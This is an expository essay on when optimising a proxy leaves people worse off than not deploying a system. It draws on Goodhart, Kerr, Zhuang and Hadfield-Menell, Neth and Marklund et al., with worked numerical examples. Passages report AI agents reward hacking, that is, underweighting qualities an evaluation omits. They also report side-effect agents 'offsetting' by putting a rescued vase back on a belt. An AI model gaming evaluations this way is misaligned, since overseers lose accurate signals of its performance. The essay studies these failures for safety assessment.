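# When optimising a proxy leaves things worse than not deploying the system

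## Proxies, true utility and the option of not deploying

Proxy optimisation means improving a measurable substitute for something that people value but cannot easily measure. Schools raise test scores because they care about education, governments pursue GDP because they care about welfare, and universities count citations because they care about good research. Optimising a proxy that leaves out some of what people value will usually produce less than the best possible result. This alone is a poor reason not to deploy a system, since the result may still be better than what people had before. The case for not deploying it rests on a stronger claim, which needs its own argument, that maximising the proxy makes people worse off than they would have been without the system.

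*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a content feed whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each of these is an *attribute*, a feature of the world that affects how good the outcome is. *True utility* is how good the outcome is by everything the people concerned care about, which in this example is the sum of the four attributes. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers therefore tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. That objective is the *proxy*, the measurable thing that the system optimises in place of true utility. Diversity and well-being still contribute to true utility, but the proxy omits them,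 so they are called *unmentioned attributes*.

User attention and screen space are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. This limit is the *resource constraint*, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write as a cap of 100 on the sum of the squared attributes. Before the system is deployed, the feed is chronological or random, and they assume that such a feed does well on diversity and well-being. The *baseline* is the true utility that would result without the system. When they optimised the proxy, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting value whichever two of the four attributes they included in the proxy.

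So the question is this: when is true utility after deployment lower than the baseline?

We can ask whether deploying a system left things worse without writing true utility down. True utility can include fairness and beauty as well as money, and it can be far too complicated for any machine to use as an objective, which is why people use proxies. A proxy can fail by omitting attributes that people value. This is the simplest case to analyse, and limits on measurement make it common. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, mentions two other kinds of failure: a proxy can include every attribute but give them the wrong weights, or it can track something that nobody values in itself because it correlates with something people do value.

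### Where the worry comes from

The worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that he meant genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is looser. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of an article that also first appeared in 1975, is closer to the present topic. It argues that people do what brings rewards, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, so professors sensibly concentrate on research. One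 insurer judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when they received too little but not when they received too much, so new staff soon learned to pay when in doubt. *Of myths and moonshine*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), describes the problem in terms of optimisation. If a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a good deal about one of those variables.

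Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it can then be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. An Alignment Forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, argues that Russell's remark is not obviously true. The remark is likely to hold when the system drives some variable to values it would not reach naturally, but this is less clear when the variables only need to take plausible values.

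The more serious limitation is that none of the three compares the result with what would have happened without the scheme. A correlation can collapse while everyone ends up better off. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give the case of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests then become less informative about each other, but they note that it does not follow that the outcome is worse than it would have been without the training. Kerr's universities may neglect teaching and still do better than universities with no rewards for anything, but he does not compare the two. The cobra story, which Manheim and Garrabrant also retell, does include the comparison that a case against deployment needs, though its history is doubtful. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred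 cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before the bounty.

### One system in two worlds

Neth has an example small enough to work by hand. The world has two attributes, x and y; he suggests happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y. Each attribute has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take, and here both floors are 0. The resource constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The 20 can be read as a budget. Happiness uses 4 units of it at level 2, 8 at level 3 and 16 at level 4, so each further step uses twice as much as the last. Beauty uses the same amounts at each level. Because beauty is hard to measure, the system maximises happiness (x) and ignores beauty (y).

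As long as y is above its floor, the system can lower y and spend the freed budget on x, so it stops only when y reaches 0. Beauty at level 0 still uses one unit of the budget, because 2^0 = 1, which leaves 19 units for happiness. The proxy's optimum is therefore x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is about 4.25.

Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting state. In Neth's model, only the system changes the state of the world, so the baseline is the true utility of the starting state. If the world starts at (3, 3), the baseline is 6 and the system lowers true utility to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), the baseline is 4 and the system raises true utility to 4.25. The proxy, the constraint and the final state are the same in both cases, so deciding whether to deploy the system requires knowing the starting state as well as the system and its objective. In this example, deployment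 lowers true utility when the baseline is above 4.25 and raises it when the baseline is below.

In the second world, deploying the system narrowly avoids a worse result than not deploying it, and only because of the floor on y. If y could fall to −1, the system would push it that low, x would rise only slightly, to about 4.29, and true utility would end near 3.29, well below the baseline of 4.

The end state is only part of the story, because somebody might stop the system early. Neth leaves the route open. One natural route has the system spend whatever part of the budget lies idle before it takes anything from y. At (3, 3) the two attributes use 16 of the 20 units, so 4 lie idle; at (2, 2) they use 8, and 12 lie idle. The two worlds then develop like this:

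| Stage | First world (x, y) | True utility | Second world (x, y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Idle budget spent | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| y at 2 | (4, 2) | 6 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| y at 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| y at its floor | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

True utility in the first world follows the typical curve. It climbs while the system puts idle resources to use, peaks at 6.58, and then declines as the system starts to sacrifice beauty for happiness. At x = 4 it is back at 6, where it began. This is the *break-even point*, the amount of optimisation at which true utility has fallen back to the baseline. Any further optimisation leaves people worse off than if the system had not been deployed. The proxy rises throughout, so someone who watched only x would not see the decline.

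*Over-optimisation* means optimising the proxy past the point where true utility peaks. It begins well before the break-even point. In the first world, true utility is falling between x = 3.58 and x = 4, but people are still better off than when they started. In the second world, over-optimisation begins at x = 4 and wipes out 1.75 of the 2 points the system had gained, and there is no break-even point. A fall in true utility is a good reason to stop the system, but it does not by itself show that deploying the system was a mistake.

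In the first world, most of the damage happens between break-even and the proxy's optimum, where x rises by a quarter of a point and y falls by two points. This is because, at these levels, a small increase in happiness uses up as much of the budget as a large amount of beauty.

In some worlds, optimising the proxy lowers true utility from the first step. The best feasible state splits the budget evenly, at x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. A world that starts there has no unused budget, so any increase in x lowers true utility. Neth allows that a proxy can be a good guide near the starting state, and that designers may hope for one that is, but nothing in the model guarantees it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove conditions under which true utility must eventually fall, and Neth proposes his own conditions under which it ends lower than it started.

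### Two losses

People who complain that a proxy "fails" may have either of two quantities in mind, and Neth gives each a name.

The *ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. In the example it is 6.64 minus 4.25, or about 2.4, in both worlds, because it does not depend on the status quo. The *actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the status quo minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 in the first world and −0.25 in the second, where the negative loss is a gain.

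The actual loss can never exceed the ideal loss, because the best feasible state is at least as good as the status quo. A positive actual loss therefore implies a positive ideal loss, but the converse does not hold. A critic who shows that a feed falls far short of the best feed anyone could build has established an ideal loss, perhaps a large one, but has not yet given a reason to prefer the chronological feed.

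The ideal loss does help in deciding whether a better objective is worth its cost. Suppose people could find out what true utility is and maximise that instead, at some cost c. Neth points out that this beats maximising the proxy as long as c is no greater than the ideal loss, so in the example a better objective is worth up to 2.4. But this compares only two ways of deploying a system, and people may also be able to not deploy one. In the first world, the better objective yields 6.64 − c and not deploying yields 6, so the better objective is worth having only if it costs less than about 0.64. A research programme that cost 1 would meet Neth's condition but leave people at 5.64, worse off than if nobody had built anything. In the second world, where not deploying yields 4, the same programme would be well worth its cost.

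Only the actual loss, then, can be a reason not to deploy, and only its sign matters for that decision. The sizes of both losses make sense only if true utility has a scale with meaningful intervals, like temperature. Neth assumes such a scale when he defines the losses, but many people doubt that value has one. Finding the sign requires only a judgement about whether the state the system would bring about is better or worse than the state without it. That judgement can still be hard, since the unmentioned attributes are often the ones that nobody knows how to measure. It also depends on describing the state without the system correctly. Neth can use the starting point because nothing in his model changes when the system is absent, but a real feed, school or economy would go on changing without it.

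## Deciding what not deploying means

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, like Neth, use the state of the world at deployment as the baseline. In their model, the human wants to improve the world but can't change anything without the robot, so if the robot isn't deployed, the world stays in its initial state forever, whereas the real world would keep changing.

A small change to Neth's example shows how much depends on this. His first world started at a true utility of 6 and the second at 4, and the system took both to 4.25. Suppose that the worlds also drift. Without the system, the first loses half a point a year through neglect, and the second gains half a point a year because its inhabitants keep improving it. With the system, both still end at 4.25, since that end state depends on the budget and the floors and not on the starting point. After four years the comparison looks like this:

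| | First world (decaying) | Second world (improving) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| After four years without the system | 4 | 6 |
| After four years with the system | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Change against the starting state | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| Change against the path without the system | +0.25 | −1.75 |

Comparing a system with a frozen starting state makes it look too good in an improving world, where people would have gained more without it. In a decaying world, the same comparison makes the system look too bad, because it counts a decline that would have happened anyway as the system's effect.

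### The path without the system

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds this drift into the baseline. It describes the world as a set of states and a set of actions. Each action has a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other when the agent takes that action. The paper adds a *no-agent transition matrix*, which gives the probabilities when nobody has deployed the agent. This matrix covers everything that would happen anyway, including what people do.

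The *baseline value* is the expected total true utility of the states the world would pass through without the agent, with later states given less weight. These states start from the one the world is in when the agent becomes available, and repeatedly applying the no-agent matrix gives the rest. Any performance below the baseline value is detrimental. The expectation is partly over the designer's uncertainty about exactly how the world works. It also covers their uncertainty about how to write down their own preferences, even if they could do so given enough time.

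The paper works this out for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. One square is the best place to be and another the worst, both placed at random, and their influence fades with distance. People have already been improving this world, so it starts fairly near the best square. Without the agent, it moves one square closer at each step with probability 0.8, and otherwise stays put. Each step counts for 0.9 of the one before. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 is the value of staying on the starting square forever and 3.7 comes from the progress people would make on their own. An agent that froze this world would show no loss against the starting state, but people would lose almost half of the value they would have had without it.

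### From detrimental to catastrophic

A robot that knocks over a vase also ends up below the baseline value, but that is hardly a catastrophe. To separate such harms from catastrophes, Marklund and colleagues need a second reference point. They reject the best possible outcome because a result that falls short of it may still be an improvement. They also reject the worst possible outcome, because that is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the usual worry about misaligned AI is that it causes a disaster as a by-product. They compare this to people who clear a rainforest and harm the animals without intending to.

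Their second reference point is the *orthogonal value*, the expected true utility of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the sequence must be statistically independent of true utility and have the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The actual world fits what people want, partly because they have arranged it to suit themselves and continue to do so. They also evolved to suit it, which is why they like the oxygen it contains. Orthogonal value is roughly the utility that would remain without this fit between people and the world.

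Write B for the baseline value, O for the orthogonal value and V for the value that the agent achieves. Performance is *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

With η = 0, the condition holds if V is no higher than the baseline, B. With η = 1, it holds if V is no higher than the orthogonal value, O. In between, the largest η that satisfies the condition is (B − V)/(B − O), the fraction of the distance from B to O that the agent has lowered V. In the grid, O is 0, because a path chosen without knowing about the two special squares gains as much on average as it loses. If a broken vase lowers V by 0.01, the robot has moved it about 0.1% of the way.

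For the agent that froze the world, the fraction is 3.7 divided by 7.8, or 47 per cent. Marklund and colleagues describe catastrophic performance as the undoing of benefits that people have built up, but in the frozen world people keep everything they had built and stop gaining more. Many people would think that much less serious than losing half of what they have. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, so anyone who uses it should also say how much of the loss is destruction and how much is missed progress.

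The paper then moves from positions on a grid, which people care little about, to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A person has spent a long time building a city, and an AI may join in to help. Suppose the world is 1,000 blocks long in each direction and has 440 kinds of block. A program of 12 symbols is enough to pick an arrangement of the blocks uniformly at random, which destroys the city, since hardly any arrangement contains a building. Another short program destroys it by filling the world with air. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no other program of 12 symbols would do much better, because it would have to describe the parks and buildings that the designer likes. By the same argument, orthogonal value is well above the worst case. A designer with a phobia of spiders would detest a city of giant spiders, but 12 symbols are too few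 to describe one.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could contrive a language in which the ideal city has the shortest program. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological, which seems fair, though they leave open whether a deeper reason explains why simple states are rarely desirable. The definition also makes sense only if B is greater than O, which is not the case in a world that people have been making steadily worse. Measuring the degree of catastrophe, like measuring the sizes of Neth's two losses, requires a scale of value with meaningful intervals. The degree matters when the harm is uncertain and someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

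### What an idle agent leaves behind

The definition assumes a no-agent matrix but includes no method for finding one. Researchers who study side effects have had to be more specific, because they measure change against a baseline state. To get an agent to do its task without wrecking its surroundings, they subtract from its reward a penalty that grows as the world moves away from that baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried three baseline states in very small simulated worlds.

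One baseline was the starting state. In the test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent has to reach a certain square. The agent can get there just as fast without touching the sushi. But once the customer eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so under two of the three penalties tested, the agent took the dish off the belt. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) makes the general point that a starting-state baseline counts all natural change as a side effect.

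The next baseline was the *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. With it, the agent left the sushi alone. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With several of the penalties, it lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. It disappeared under the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses that baseline, partly to avoid penalising one action many times.

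For judging a deployment, though, plain inaction is a better baseline than stepwise inaction. The rescued vase counts against the agent only because the penalty measures how far the outcome is from the baseline, regardless of whether it is better or worse. An assessor who compares true utility would count the vase as a gain. A comparison with stepwise inaction can also miss harm that has already happened. Suppose a system has lowered true utility from 6 to 4 over several years, and switching it off would leave people at 4 because whatever it displaced will not come back. Keeping it running is then no worse than stopping today, even though deploying it lowered true utility by 2. The stepwise comparison is the right one for deciding whether to switch the system off.

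Plain inaction fails in a different way when the agent's job requires constant control. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway. If it does nothing, the car probably crashes. Almost any driving looks good compared with a crash, but without the agent a person would have been driving. They also note that an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there, so a world with an idle agent may differ from a world with no agent.

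*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) avoided this problem by comparing with the world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. It imagines a start signal sent through an unreliable wire, and compares the worlds where the signal arrives with the worlds where it does not. The wire makes the AI's absence an accident, but in practice the absence usually has a cause. Towns without a system may lack it because they are poor, and their other problems are then no evidence about what the system does. The paper also concedes in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably just try to turn the AI on again, so a world in which the AI failed to start once is a poor picture of a world that has decided to do without it.

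### More convenient baselines

Once the system is running, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, which makes a baseline that is easier to define attractive. Before settling on the no-agent matrix, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) used the best result that an *uninformed policy* can achieve as their baseline in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is uninformed if it carries no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. The standard example is a neural network with random settings. A humanoid robot controlled by such a network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In their example of an agent that writes code for an energy grid, random actions might cause a few minor disruptions, but the grid would otherwise run much as its human managers run it now.

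So an ignorant system can stand in for not deploying one as long as its actions have no effect. The highway is again a counterexample, because random steering and no steering both end in a crash. They accept a version of this point in their later paper, where they decline to use random actions as a baseline because in some environments such actions could radically change the state of the world.

Machine learning has its own baseline, the *reference policy*, which is the behaviour optimisation starts from. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with true reward under the reference policy, but ending up with less true reward than that policy achieves. One of the paper's cases is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars affect the flow of many human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward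 is low total commuting time. The reference policy is a standard model of how people drive, so the traffic it produces is close to what the roads would have without the system.

For a chatbot, the reference policy is a much worse match for not deploying. It is usually the language model before developers optimised it against a learned model of human preferences. If the final chatbot is worse than that earlier model, the optimisation was a mistake, but people may still be better off with the chatbot than with none. People may also be worse off than before either model existed, even if the optimisation improved the chatbot. Marklund and colleagues similarly object that a reference policy may already be rather good, so performing below it need not be detrimental.

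Companies often compare a new version of a product with the previous one. If true utility would be 6 without the product, 4 with the first version and 4.5 with the second, releasing the second version is an improvement, but the product is still harmful. The previous version is a sensible baseline if it would keep running without the update. But comparing the two versions can't show whether the product should exist, and a company can release a long series of improvements without ever considering that question.

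### When a rival would deploy anyway

If a developer holds back, somebody else may deploy a similar system. Suppose true utility is 6 if nobody deploys, 5 if developer A does, and 4.5 if A abstains and a less careful rival deploys instead. If the rival is certain to go ahead, A's baseline is 4.5, and deploying raises true utility by 0.5. The baseline is 6 for a regulator who can stop both developers, or for the developers themselves if they can make a binding agreement, and against that baseline A's system lowers true utility by 1.

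Both calculations are correct, but they concern different decisions by different people. A's half-point gain is no reason for a regulator to allow the system, and showing that everyone would be better off without such systems doesn't show that A would improve matters by abstaining alone. If each developer expects the other to deploy, each may be right that its own release does a little good, even though the two releases together leave everyone worse off than if both had abstained. Similarly, an experiment that takes a few people off a social network doesn't show what life would be like without the network, because everybody they know is still on it.

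The claim that a rival would deploy anyway also needs evidence, particularly from a developer that would profit from believing it. Let p be the probability that the rival deploys if A abstains. A's baseline is then 6 − 1.5p, and deploying beats it only if p is greater than two thirds, so a vague sense that someone will probably deploy is not enough. A should also ask whether its own plans are making the rival hurry.

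### Questions to settle first

An assessor has to say whose utility counts. Marklund and colleagues score every outcome by the designer's preferences, and explicitly define catastrophe from the designer's perspective. That is reasonable in a theory of whether designers get what they want. But a feed that earns its designers a fortune and makes its users miserable could be well above the designers' baseline. If true utility is to cover everyone affected, the assessor must decide who counts as affected, including people who never use the system, and how to weigh their gains and losses against each other.

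The choice also depends on the period considered. Suppose the rival in the last example is certain to deploy but needs two years to do so. If we add up true utility year by year, A's system yields 25 over five years and abstaining yields 25.5, so A should abstain. Over ten years, the system yields 50 and abstaining yields 48, so A should deploy. The answer changes at six years. Discounting can settle such questions without anyone noticing. With the factor of 0.9 used in the grid example, everything after the first 25 steps carries only about 7 per cent of the total weight, so if a step is a year, harm that takes a generation to appear hardly affects the result.

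Finally, the assessor must say what would take the system's place if the developer withheld it. For the energy grid it is probably the present operators, and for the car a human driver. For a content feed it might be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or television, and these could give quite different baselines. If nobody knows which it would be, the assessor can compare the system with each plausible substitute. If the system does worse than all of them, the case against deploying it holds whichever one people would use.

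## Checking whether the proxy and what it omits share a fixed resource

After choosing a baseline, an assessor can check whether the system would gain anything by lowering the attributes its proxy omits. It would if those attributes use a resource that could raise the proxy instead. For example, a school that wants higher test scores can free up teaching hours by cutting music lessons. The school would gain nothing by making pupils unkind to each other, so the pursuit of scores gives it no reason to do so, though pupils may become unkind for other reasons.

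### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world with L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. True utility, U(s), is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of one attribute is always better if the others stay the same. Attribute i cannot go below its floor, bᵢ. A cost function C, which is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, determines what is possible. A state is feasible if

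C(s) ≤ 0.

In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, C is 2^x + 2^y − 20. In the content feed, it is the sum of the four squared attributes minus 100, which increases with each attribute as long as none is negative. In each case, the attributes share a fixed resource in the sense that they all enter the same function, so the room one takes up is not available to the others.

The designers choose J of the attributes, with J < L, and give the system a proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in those J attributes and does not depend on the rest. The system then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume very little about the route, but they do assume *complete optimisation*, which means that, given enough time, the proxy gets as close as you like to the highest value any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest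 value.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the state of the world s(t) converges to a final state s\*, then every unmentioned attribute k is at its floor there (s\*ₖ = bₖ).

To prove it, suppose that some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor at s\*. Lower it by a small amount ε, without going below the floor. Because C is strictly increasing, this makes C strictly smaller than it was, which leaves some room under the limit. Because C is continuous, that room is enough to raise some mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ. Write eₖ and eⱼ for one unit of each attribute. The new state is

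s′ = s\* − εeₖ + δeⱼ,

and it is feasible. The proxy ignores k and increases with j, so it is higher at s′ than at s\*. But as the path approaches s\*, the proxy approaches its value at s\*, and so it never gets close to the higher value that s′ shows to be possible. This contradicts complete optimisation.

The same trade occurs in the feed. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality are both at 7 and that diversity and well-being are both at 1. The squares add up to 100, so the fixed resource is fully used. Lowering diversity to 0 frees one unit, which raises revenue to about 7.07. The proxy gains 0.07 and true utility loses 0.93, but the system makes the trade because diversity doesn't count towards the proxy.

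None of this shows that deploying the system does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note after the proof that the result is not surprising and "may not even be suboptimal". For example, if true utility is 3x + y and the limit is x + y ≤ 10, the best feasible state is (10, 0), which a system that maximises x will reach. A suboptimal end state may still be better than the baseline, as in Neth's second world. Guaranteeing a loss requires conditions beyond those of Theorem 1, on how quickly returns diminish and how low the floors are, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell supply in a second theorem.

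### Separate limits and wrong weights

The proof depends on a single limit that covers both attributes. Suppose instead that x and y have separate limits, x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 10. Lowering y then frees nothing that could raise x, so maximising x doesn't require lowering y. It doesn't require protecting y either, so the system may still damage y by accident, as a factory can pollute a river without needing its water. An assessor who finds no shared resource has therefore ruled out only one cause of harm, the one that gets worse as the system gets better at its task.

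When attributes do share a limit, including all of them in the proxy is not enough to prevent a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, but some of those states may be bad. They prove that, when the attributes are bounded, some proxy of this kind will bring true utility down to a given level or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state at or below that level.

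If we take the baseline as the level, this becomes a test for harm. In Neth's first world, the baseline was 6. Suppose the designers include beauty but give happiness w times as much weight, so that the proxy is wx + y. With w = 4, the system ends at (4, 2), where true utility is 6, equal to the baseline. Any larger weight leaves people worse off than not deploying the system. Once w reaches 19, beauty falls to its floor, as it did when the proxy left it out.

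Cross and colleagues show only that harmful proxies exist, and they say they have not worked out how likely training is to produce one. They also note that some worlds have no such proxy, though they consider these worlds unnatural. The world with separate limits is one of them. Its frontier is the single state (10, 10), so every proxy that increases with both attributes leads to the best possible outcome.

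### A worker's ten hours

Economists had studied a similar problem nearly three decades earlier, with a worker's effort as the shared resource. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward part of the work. In one of their examples, a homeowner who hires a contractor can easily check whether the job is finished on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

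A contractor puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. The contractor's pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate multiplied by measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus rate is zero. This result holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, whereas economists usually explain weak bonuses by the risk they impose on workers.

Suppose the contractor is happy to work ten hours for a fixed wage, and the job is worth √(t₁t₂) to the homeowner. Without a bonus, the contractor doesn't care how the hours are divided, so does as the homeowner asks and spends five on each task, which makes the job worth 5. If the homeowner adds a bonus for the measured task, each hour moved to that task earns more money and is no more tiring, so the contractor spends all ten hours there and the job is worth nothing. Any positive bonus rate, however small, has this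 effect. A penalty on measured performance would instead make the contractor avoid the measured task.

Unlike Kerr's examples, this one compares a bonus with no bonus, so the result amounts to a theorem for not deploying the incentive. But the theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The contractor's cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂, so an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other.
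- The job is worth nothing if the unmeasured task gets no effort.
- Pay is a linear function of measured performance.
- The contractor does a certain amount of work without any bonus, and is willing to divide it as the homeowner wishes.

The last of these provides the baseline. If a contractor on a fixed wage would do no work, the bonus would have no existing work to make worse.

The result also depends heavily on the second assumption, that total hours are fixed. The ten hours above were fixed only to keep the arithmetic simple, and a bonus can increase total hours as well as redirect them. If the job is worth √(t₁t₂), extra hours on the measured task add nothing when the other task gets none, so a split of 20 and 0 is worth nothing, as is 10 and 0. Suppose instead that the job is worth √t₁ + √t₂, so that careless work still has some value. The even split of ten hours is then worth 4.47,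 and 10 and 0 is worth 3.16. The bonus still does harm if the contractor keeps to ten hours, but if it leads the contractor to work more than 20, the job is worth more than before. Whether the two of them are better off together then depends on how much of a burden the extra hours are to the contractor.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to several facts that fit their theory. Home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. Fast-food firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of their sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profits. Franchisees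 also own the long-term value of the business, which gives them a reason to look after it that salaried managers lack.

These patterns show what employers choose, which is weaker evidence than a trial of the same job with and without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves note that remodelling contracts may lack the clauses for another reason, since homeowners often change the design halfway through and so void any agreed deadline.

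### The same model with computing as the budget

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economists' model to AI agents. The worker's hours become a finite amount of computing, and the tasks become the qualities of a good answer, only some of which an evaluation covers. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more resources into an unevaluated quality than would be best, and generally puts in fewer.

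Unlike the robot in Theorem 1, their agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what people really want. Suppose that two qualities are equally important, that each equals the square root of the computing allocated to it, and that the agent gives the unevaluated quality half the weight of the evaluated one. With ten units of computing, the agent allocates 8 to the evaluated quality and 2 to the other. True utility, the sum of the two qualities, is then 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an even split.

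Wang and Huang conclude that this kind of distortion is built into any finite evaluation and can't be fixed like an ordinary bug. But they measure loss against the best possible allocation, so they have shown at most that an ideal loss in Neth's sense (0.23 in the example) is unavoidable, not that a loss against the baseline is.

### Slack in the budget

A system doesn't need to take resources from an omitted attribute while other resources are unused. In the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, spare resources only delay the trade-off, because a strictly increasing proxy always rises with more resources. But many real proxies have a ceiling, such as a test score that can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose the contractor's bonus stops growing after six hours on the measured task. The contractor is then willing to spend the other four hours on the unmeasured task, and the job is worth √24, or 4.90,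 which is slightly below 5 but far above 0.

Waste also counts as slack. If an office files every form twice, stopping can free time for all its other work, and every attribute can improve at once. Although raising any attribute always uses some of the shared resource, the model rules out improving them all at once only for states already at the limit, where C(s) = 0. The model does leave out inventions that change C itself.

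Reorganising the work can also remove slack. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that if schools could separate the teaching of basic skills from the teaching of higher-level thinking, different teachers could do the two jobs. A bonus for basic skills would then have no effect on how the other teacher spends the day. But the school still pays both from one salary budget, so if it responds to the scores by hiring more teachers of basic skills and fewer of the other kind, basic skills still gain at the expense of higher-level thinking.

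### Attributes that rise together

Increasing one attribute sometimes makes another easier to increase. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the economists' definitions, under which two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and *complements* if it lowers that cost.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show what this does to the best bonus. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. Let k₁₂ be the amount by which effort on one task raises the worker's marginal cost on the other, and k₂₂ the amount by which effort on the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. If the measurement is free of noise and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

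B₁ − B₂ × k₁₂/k₂₂.

Suppose that B₁, B₂ and k₂₂ are all 1. If the tasks have no effect on each other, k₁₂ is 0 and the best rate is 1. If they are substitutes with k₁₂ = 0.5, the best rate is 0.5, and if they are perfect substitutes with k₁₂ = 1, it is 0. If they are complements with k₁₂ = −0.5, it is 1.5. For example, a teacher may find it easier to teach reasoning to pupils who read well. That teacher should perhaps get a larger bonus for reading scores than if reasoning didn't matter, because the bonus also encourages teaching reasoning.

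A system can also push a proxy only so far if it needs some of the omitted attribute to produce it. This limit doesn't arise in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where a feasible state remains feasible when any attribute falls to its floor. Suppose that true utility is √(xy), that x + y can be at most 10, and that y must be at least a fifth of x, perhaps because exhausted staff can't keep output up. A system that maximises x stops at about x = 8.33 and y = 1.67, where true utility is 3.73. This is a loss for people who started at (5, 5), but a gain for those who started at (2, 2).

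Showing that two attributes tend to rise together is therefore not enough, because they may do so at ordinary levels but diverge when a system pushes one of them hard. Wang and Huang argue similarly that, although effort spent on reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, an agent still puts too little effort into any unevaluated quality that is imperfectly correlated with the evaluated ones.

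### Systems that enlarge the budget

A system may also create more of the resource it uses. People can then gain overall even if the omitted attribute falls to its minimum, provided the resource grows enough to make up for that loss.

Suppose again that true utility is √(xy) and that x and y share a budget of 10. People start at (5, 5), so the baseline utility is 5. The system cuts y to its floor of 1 and spends everything else on x. If it also doubles the budget to 20, x reaches 19 and true utility is 4.36, so people are worse off despite having twice the resources. If it triples the budget to 30, x reaches 29 and true utility is 5.39, which is a gain. At a budget of 26, true utility equals the baseline.

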